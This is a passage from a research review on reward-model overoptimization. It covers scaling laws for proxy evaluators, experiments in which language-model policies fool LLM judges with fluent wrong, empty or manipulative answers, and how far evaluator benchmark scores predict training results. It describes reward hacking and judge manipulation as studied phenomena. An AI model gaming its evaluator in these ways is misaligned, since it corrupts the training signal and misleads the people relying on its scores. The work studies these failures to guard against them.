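In their experiments, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold evaluator and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these answers into as many as 300,000 comparisons. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score. One optimization method was best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The other, tilting, gives each sampled answer a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

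With clean labels, the square root of ln M explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse, explaining 80% and 57% of the variation, respectively, for the smallest proxy. The true scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met.

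The evidence for the exact form is weaker than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fits almost as well as its square root (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The data do clearly show that returns diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate.

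### The price of twice the budget

The law also suggests optimizing up to a divergence of about ln(pM). Stopping earlier wastes some of the data, and going further risks overoptimization.

Suppose a laboratory has reached this point with 10,000 comparisons and wants to use twice the divergence. Ignoring constants, ln M must double from 9.2 to 18.4 nats, which means squaring the number of comparisons to 100 million. The gain would be only √2 times as large, an increase of 41%. Doubling the gain would take four times the divergence, which requires 10,000 to the fourth power, or ten thousand trillion, comparisons.

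The constants can reduce this requirement considerably. If p, the share of answers relevant to a typical prompt, is only 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a budget of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Doubling that to 9.2 nats takes a million comparisons instead of 100 million. The laboratory starts from a smaller budget, so each doubling takes fewer comparisons. Nobody has measured p for real preference data.

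For *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba collected as many comparisons as it could from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and got about 15 million. With p set to 1, that many comparisons support a budget of 16.5 nats, which is about 1.8 times the budget for 10,000 comparisons but takes 1,500 times the data. Doubling the budget from there would require squaring the number of comparisons, to 225 trillion. AI models can label comparisons far more cheaply than people can, but then the law describes how well the reward model learns the labelling model's preferences, and any errors in those preferences remain.

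A laboratory can also collect comparisons in rounds, retraining the reward model on answers from the latest policy, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a and b stay the same in each round and the distances d add up, the gold score after k rounds is d(a − b ln d + b ln k), which peaks at k times the original distance. Two rounds would therefore withstand four times the KL divergence. If each round needs the same number of new comparisons, the total only doubles, whereas the 2026 law would raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

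The difference is enormous, and no experiment in either paper settles it. Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses all the pairs with no knowledge of the scores, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail once the rounds become too short, and they did not test it with repeated rounds. Retraining probably helps a great deal, because it supplies comparisons where the policy has moved. It is much less certain that a and b stay the same as the policy improves, since the answers presumably become harder to compare.

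### Larger reward models in practice

Curves measured against a gold evaluator matter only if they carry over to ordinary training. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy of 9 billion parameters against reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion, built from the same data. They measured the policy's average score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and general knowledge, which was 50.7 before reinforcement learning. With a standard algorithm and four sampled answers per prompt, training raised the average to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. With 16 answers, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6. Across all their settings, using the reward model that was 3.6 times as large improved the average by 0.6 to 1.6 points over the smaller one.

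Under a logarithmic trend, such a small increase in size should produce only a modest gain. Part of the shortfall also comes from outside the evaluator. When Hou and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, performance rose considerably more than it did in training. The reward models could therefore recognise better answers that the policy did not learn to write.

The benefit depended on the task. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had learned noise in the human preferences. Similarly, *WorldPM* found no clear trend with data or size on matters of taste, although its reward models became steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers with more data and parameters, and the larger ones improved on questions with a correct answer. However,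 *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that enlarging the judge helped in creative writing even when it was already larger than the policy.

Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the policy. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues also saw a smaller gain in their larger policy. A better policy has less left to learn from the same evaluator, so these smaller gains are not evidence of more hacking. The harm from an evaluator that falls behind may therefore be hard to notice, because the policy just stops improving.

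### From the laws to a forecast

For a forecast, the amount of optimization matters more than the size of the policy. If each new policy moves about as far from its starting point as the last one, these results give little reason to expect growing exploitation, even if the evaluator stays the same size. But if laboratories keep increasing that distance, a reward model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons will not withstand the added optimization for long. Adding parameters helps only logarithmically, and adding comparisons may help even less. Laboratories would then have to refresh the data, use evaluators that do not depend on preferences, or stop optimizing earlier.

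In principle, a developer can always stop optimizing earlier. Both sets of results describe a best achievable score, which a developer gets by stopping at the peak. The gap in exploitability then need not widen, though progress on that task stalls. In practice, the developer has to know where the peak is, and the proxy score doesn't show it.

A KL penalty is not a reliable substitute for a larger evaluator. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar result with a 14-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter policy. It tested four penalty weights, the largest 100 times the smallest, and all the policies showed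 similar reward hacking when the gold judge scored them.

Extrapolating any of these curves to frontier models is risky because even their shape is uncertain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results well for models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, but a curve of the form d(a − b d) fitted about equally well. The two curves decline at different rates after the peak, so their predictions can differ greatly beyond the data.

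How much an evaluator must grow may also depend on how extreme its rare errors are. Suppose that one answer in a million is worthless but gets 1,000 points too many. A policy can raise that answer's probability to 1% with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the starting model, and its average reward rises by about 10 points even though its answers are no better. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, a policy can obtain arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors, but the researchers caution that future sources of reward might.

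Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the laws may break down once models can. That assumption was fair for GPT-3 models but is no longer safe. Their gold evaluator and that of Aouad and colleagues were both networks, so neither experiment includes the errors people make when they label answers, or any difference between the labels and what people want.

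Much current training moves the policy much further from its starting point than these experiments did. Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-n with at most 8,192 answers, which amounts to 8 nats, and they did not test reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025), a widely cited recipe for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other recipes that do the same and a few that keep the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the total distance has no fixed limit. DAPO can drop the penalty partly because its reward comes from checking answers, so a shortage of comparisons can't weaken it. If a laboratory trained as long against a learned evaluator of essays or advice, it would reach distances at which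 neither law has been tested.

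## Does the gap or the evaluator's own quality decide how badly it is fooled?

The scaling laws relate overoptimization to the evaluator's size and data and to how far the policy moves, but not to how capable the policy is compared with its evaluator, which some researchers expect to matter most. On this *gap account*, a judge is hard to fool while it is much more capable than the policy and becomes easy to fool as the policy catches up. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the difference in skill between the overseer and the system it oversees. On the *judge account*, how badly a judge is fooled depends on how readily it accepts wrong answers, whoever writes them, so even a weak policy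 can fool a poor judge, and a good judge holds up against a strong policy.

Most experiments cannot distinguish between these accounts. If an experimenter keeps the policy and swaps in a weaker judge, both the judge's quality and its lead over the policy fall. Kenton and colleagues saw faster hacking after such a swap, as we would expect under either account. Measuring the evaluator lead doesn't help if there is only one policy, because the lead then subtracts the same amount for policy accuracy from every judge's AUC and ranks the judges in the same order. To separate the accounts, experimenters need a crossed design, in which at least two policies face several judges and some pairings have similar leads but different judges.

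### Twelve pairings on grade-school mathematics

Wang ran such an experiment in 2026. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Eight frozen judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, graded solutions without seeing the correct answers. Four judges graded both policies and four graded only one, for a total of 12 pairings. Each pairing had two to four runs of at least 150 steps, with no KL penalty.

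Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. At that threshold it also accepted some share of wrong answers, FPR₀. If the share later rises to FPR, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The value of h is 0 if training has changed nothing and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, so h rose to about 0.8.

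| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC | Evaluator lead | Steps until h reaches 0.3 | h in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 0.29 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 2.75 | 49 | 0.37 |
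| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.762 | 1.87 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.697 | 0.39 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.842 | 2.38 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.759 | 1.86 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.829 | 2.29 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.702 | 0.41 | 18 | 0.98 |

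The main comparison is between the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which has a lead of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which has a lead of 1.49. If the gap decided how badly a judge is fooled, the judge with the larger lead should take at least as long to be fooled. Instead, it was fooled 2.6 times sooner at a threshold of 30% and 3.5 times sooner at 50%, and its final fooled fraction was twice as high. A second pair, with leads of 1.76 and 0.99, showed a weaker version of the same result. The judge with the larger lead was fooled 1.6 times sooner at 30% and 1.9 times sooner at 50%.

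Comparing the two policies under the same judge avoids relying on AUC. For the four judges that graded both, the lead was 1.3 to 1.5 smaller with the larger policy, yet the final fooled fraction hardly changed for three of them and fell for the fourth. The one sign of a gap effect was that the larger policy brought the 7-billion-parameter judge to a fooled fraction of 50% in about 90 steps, against 192 for the smaller policy. But the two policies reached 30% at about the same time, and 50% is just above the level where this judge settled, so when a run crosses it depends largely on small fluctuations.

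Across all 12 pairings, the final fooled fraction has a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The time to reach 30% has no clearly nonzero correlation with either judge AUC or the lead.

The judges accepted more and more answers, but no pairing's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 percentage points at any evaluation. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and to 2% under the smaller OLMo-2 judge, but held steady under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be noise, so the short training recipe may have held it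 back.

The policies mostly fooled the judges with fluent solutions that had a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. The judges had accepted many wrong answers even before training began, so the policies did not need clever tricks. This helps explain why the weaker policy could fool a judge as thoroughly as the stronger one.

### How far the result reaches

Twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the two accounts statistically. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it should be wider because the pairings share judges and policies. Wang chose the two contrasting pairs in advance, but added the lead, the 30% threshold and the correlations after seeing results. The models are also small, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first.

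AUC does not fully predict how badly a judge is fooled either. On the smaller policy's answers, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, and therefore almost the same lead, but their final fooled fractions were 0.82 for Qwen and 0.67 for Llama. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less.

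The most important case for a forecast is a judge much weaker than its policy, and Wang's experiment does not include one. The Qwen3 judge had 0.39 times as many parameters as its policy, but it solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge about as quickly as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. The fooled fraction ended near 1 for both judges, so the smaller one could not have done noticeably worse.

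A judge's AUC also depends on whose answers it grades. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that it can fall just because the policy improves. Suppose a correct answer needs both the right format and the right number, and a judge checks the format perfectly but ignores the number. If q is the share of wrong answers with the right format, the judge's AUC is 1 − q/2, because it ranks correct answers above badly formatted ones but ties them with well-formatted wrong ones. In an experiment on GSM8K, training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, which would lower the AUC of such a judge from 0.92 to 0.52 with no change in the judge. In Wang's experiment, all four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the better policy's answers. AUC therefore already includes some of the gap, so the two accounts are less distinct than they first appear.

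### Stronger policies against a fixed evaluator

Older evidence from outside language models favours the gap account. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations on nine deliberately faulty rewards. They mainly varied network size, by factors of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse by the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. One reward was meant to shorten commutes but measured average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This kept the other traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. In most cases the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated, so ordinary behaviour gave little warning. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating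 trends is not enough to ensure safety.

These faults differed from the judges' errors in Wang's experiment. Only a capable agent discovered the behaviour that the traffic reward scored highest, whereas even a weak policy often makes arithmetic mistakes that a judge will miss. A policy's strength may therefore matter more when the exploit takes skill.

With language models, changing the evaluator has generally mattered more than changing the policy. Gao and colleagues found that evaluators overestimated policies of two sizes by almost the same amount, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that judge size mattered more than policy size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies of three sizes hacked GPT-4o-mini about equally. For the smallest, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. When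 the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded the same policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Using a better judge therefore reduced hacking far more than using a smaller policy did, but did not eliminate it.

In coding, stronger models have even shown smaller overestimates under fixed tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined those features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests. This is weak evidence about training, because the agents worked towards the visible tests without reinforcement learning, and a weak model may fail the hidden tests through incompetence. The 90th percentile of the overestimate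 also rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code, so developers who give stronger agents larger jobs could lose the benefit of the smaller overestimate.

### Accurate verifiers that policies still exploit

If an evaluator's quality decides how badly it is fooled, that quality must include more than accuracy on ordinary answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a rule-based answer checker, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model review the answers that the checker rejected. Fine-tuning this reviewer to verify answers raised the share of its acceptances that were right from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of right answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned reviewer, the reward diverged from the verdicts of the gold evaluator,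 GPT-4o, as the policy submitted answers with no mathematical content. Accuracy later collapsed. Training with the original reviewer showed no such failure, and the best policy it produced averaged 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks, against 55.6 with the fine-tuned one.

The original reviewer also accepted many empty answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. They suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit this flaw, which would be an effect of the gap. Other reviewers were harder to fool. One with 3 billion parameters, which gave verdicts without written reasoning, agreed closely with GPT-4o throughout training. Size alone did not determine how easily a reviewer was fooled. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the empty or manipulative answers, but a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

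Huang and colleagues found a clear gap effect in the opposite direction. Even without reward hacking, rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers as policies grew stronger, partly because the checkers failed to recognise equivalent forms of the answers to harder problems.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain exploitation by how often a policy's habits meet a judge's errors. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. For each kind of exploit, they define

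exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that use the exploit, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that the judge always accepts but the policy writes once in 10,000 answers earns about 0.03, so training may never pick it up.

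Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, then trained it against seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure came first. The exploit the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in only two. A limitation is that the exploits were planted. Before fine-tuning, the policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for any to take hold.

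They also repeated the comparison between Huang and colleagues' two reviewers, using the same starting policies for both. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned reviewer in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned reviewer was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted two of the planted exploits far more often than the original did (63% against 13% for one, and 61% against 37% for the other). The original reviewer may therefore have had fewer weaknesses to exploit, rather than Huang and colleagues' policy being too weak to exploit it.

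On this explanation, a stronger policy can be more likely to exploit its judge, because it may write more kinds of convincing errors, or less likely, because it solves more problems correctly. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy had rarely solved. On those problems, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group and gets about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy problems. A laboratory that gives each stronger policy harder problems would lose the protection that comes from solving more of them correctly.

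A judge can be fooled even when it is much stronger than the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to write answers that manipulated the judge instead of doing the task. The same strategy fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, both much stronger than the policy.

### Less exploitation with a wider gap

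Exploitation can therefore fall even as the skill gap widens. If a laboratory replaced Wang's smaller policy and 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, the evaluator's lead would fall from 2.40 to 1.49, but the final fooled fraction would halve, from 0.82 to 0.41. If judge quality matters more than the gap, a laboratory whose judges keep improving could see less hacking in each generation even as its policies pull further ahead.

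The evidence leans that way for language models, but it comes mostly from small policies and short training runs. One of Wang's two policies is three times the size of the other, and that range is too narrow to rule out the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found. Even a fooled fraction of 0.41 is poor, since the better judge still accepted about half of the larger policy's wrong answers by the end of training.

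## Does a judge that tests better also train better policies?

Scores on evaluator benchmarks have risen quickly since 2024. But these benchmarks measure only accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, while training moves a policy towards whatever its evaluator overrates. So even if an evaluator's quality largely determines how badly policies fool it, a higher score may not mean that they will fool it less.

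Suppose two judges each get 10% of a benchmark's comparisons wrong. The first errs at random, which slows training without misdirecting it. The second is wrong whenever the worse answer cites a source, which happens in 10% of the comparisons. A policy trained against the second judge learns to cite sources, real or invented. Soon most of its answers contain the feature that misleads the judge, even though both judges still score 90% on the benchmark.

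### Evaluator benchmarks since 2024

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing scores 50%. By June 2025 the leading models were close to the maximum score, so Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. Each prompt has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 77.2, while the generally stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7.

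Scores on the harder test soon rose too. An 8-billion-parameter reward model released by the company Skywork in July 2025 scores 84.1, and in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026) it still outscores a 32-billion-parameter judge that uses rubrics (82.3). Skywork's models improved more on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model favours style over substance. On the hardest comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters got 42.1% right, which is worse than guessing, and the best version of the new 8-billion-parameter model got 93.5%, according to scores reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes such gains to better preference data. Even its 1.7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one on every benchmark except the two versions of RewardBench.

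General-purpose models also do well as judges. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split most of RewardBench 2 into pairs of answers and found that the chat version of GPT-5 chose the right one 93.4% of the time, against 85.3% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The GPT-5 figure isn't directly comparable with Skywork's 84.1, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. A judge that gets 93.4% of pairs right would pick the best of four answers about 81% of the time (0.934³) if its errors were independent, and somewhat more often if they cluster on the same prompts. Scores on RewardBench 2 therefore still have some room to rise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of test results, covers 188 models on the benchmark and does not yet class it as saturated.

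An average can also hide a large weakness. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9 on RewardBench 2's questions about following precise instructions, while Skywork's reward model scored 64.1. On safety, the judge scored 72.4 and Skywork's model scored 96.7. Because policies learn to exploit a judge's weak spots during training, its lowest category score may matter more than its average.

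Newer tests cover tasks that policies have only recently taken on, and evaluators do worse on them. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled groups of two to four research reports of similar length and quality, graded them with detailed rubrics, and had doctoral students or people with doctorates check the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 78.9. The best conventional reward model averaged 63.8, and Skywork's model, which did very well on RewardBench 2, averaged 61.6. Putting four reports in the right order was harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 31% of the groups and the best judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, for 61%, though there were only 33 such groups. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. The labels also came partly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have raised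 Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores.

Video evaluators need more improvement. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), the best reward model was right in 73.6% of the pairs for which it gave a preference, but in only 61.0% of those that tested whether it could detect frames in the wrong order. Several other models did worse than chance on that test.

Evaluators' static accuracy has therefore risen on a series of tests, each harder than the last. Evaluators have clearly become better at the tasks in the older tests. It is harder to tell whether they have narrowed the gap with the policies, because the policies now produce research reports and other long work.

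### How well accuracy predicts the outcome of training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold evaluator while the other nine served as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

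share of the possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here J is a policy's average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimized against the gold evaluator with the same settings. If their gold scores are 2, 5 and 6, training against the proxy gained 3 of 4 possible points, a share of 0.75. The shortfall is the *regret* of using the proxy. A negative share means training made the policy worse.

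The rank correlation between a proxy reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, because proxies of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. The link may be even weaker in practice, because their proxies differed only in how many labels were wrong, while real reward models also differ in training data, starting model and method.

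Comparisons between very good and middling answers were the most useful for predicting results from reinforcement learning, while comparisons between middling and poor answers were the most useful for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, so it matters more whether the evaluator can rank good answers. Testing with more answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same labelling budget. Surprisingly, testing on answers from the policy itself did not consistently help.

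The choice of prompts can reverse the result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated *negatively* with how much they improved several policies. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the improvement much better. Malik and colleagues had already found that their benchmark predicted best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results less reliably, partly because of the mismatched lineages described earlier. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's quality the "proxy gap", and reports that the two matched more closely on its own test of personal preferences.

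A judge's accuracy does predict how well a policy learns in at least one setting. *RoboReward* (2026) trained vision-language models to estimate a simulated robot's progress from video, and found a strong positive correlation between the models' accuracy on held-out attempts and how well the robot learned. The held-out attempts may have resembled what the policy did later, because a simulated robot arm has a fairly narrow range of behaviour compared with a language model, which can write almost anything.

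### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy doesn't measure why a judge prefers an answer. Lai and colleagues give the example of two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. One is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is clinical and dense. A judge that chooses the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points is scored as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained against that judge will learn to write bullet points.

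Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and the specialized RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. By that measure, RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

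Across all the judges used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's later performance, while the share of comparisons with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because there were few judges and, on one of the benchmarks, their accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, which is too narrow a range to predict much. Still, these limitations do not easily explain why two judges with nearly equal accuracy had opposite results.

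### Answer-only and reasoning judges in creative writing

In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov published the most systematic comparison of test scores and training results, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They chose creative writing, where no program can check an answer. For their gold evaluator, they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had it label more stories and used those labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

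They trained two judges of each size. An *answer-only* judge picks the better story immediately, and was trained to imitate the gold evaluator's verdicts. A *reasoning* judge writes out its reasoning first, and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the gold evaluator's verdict. The reasoning judge was more accurate on the fixed test set at every size.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They learned by *online direct preference optimization*, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. Every 10 steps, up to about step 460, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with others. Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

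In eight settings, they trained the same policy against an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge of equal size. The table shows how much higher the best rating was under the answer-only judge than under the reasoning judge.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
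| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges, the less accurate type, trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the lead excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, or about a 67% win rate. Policies trained under answer-only judges also lost less between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 60 points compared with 130 under reasoning judges.

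A judge can become more accurate with further training and still produce a worse policy. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

### What size did for judge and policy

When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with answer-only judges, the average of its five best ratings rose with the judge's size, from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with an 8-billion one and 1630 with a 14-billion one. With reasoning judges, the ratings improved less regularly, and the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly higher average than the 14-billion one (1488 against 1437).

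Raychev and colleagues summarize the grid with a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount each time a model doubles in size. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy adds 176 Elo and doubling the judge adds 136. With reasoning judges, the figures are 119 and 116. If the formula held more widely, a laboratory that doubled only its policy would still get better stories, but would miss almost half the gain from doubling both. The formula is weak evidence for such a forecast because it fits six numbers to 16 configurations with one training run each.

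The timing of the peaks gives some support to the gap account. Under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. After the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked, the judge kept rating it higher while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A stronger policy may therefore find a judge's errors sooner, though Wang's experiment with two policies hardly showed this. But the 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak of the four, and the effect of policy size depended on the kind of judge. Under an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450.

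### Does the gold evaluator favour its own kind?

The ratings all come from a gold evaluator that is an answer-only Qwen3 model. If it makes the same errors as the answer-only judges, it will also give high ratings to policies that exploit those judges. One reason to worry is that, in the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

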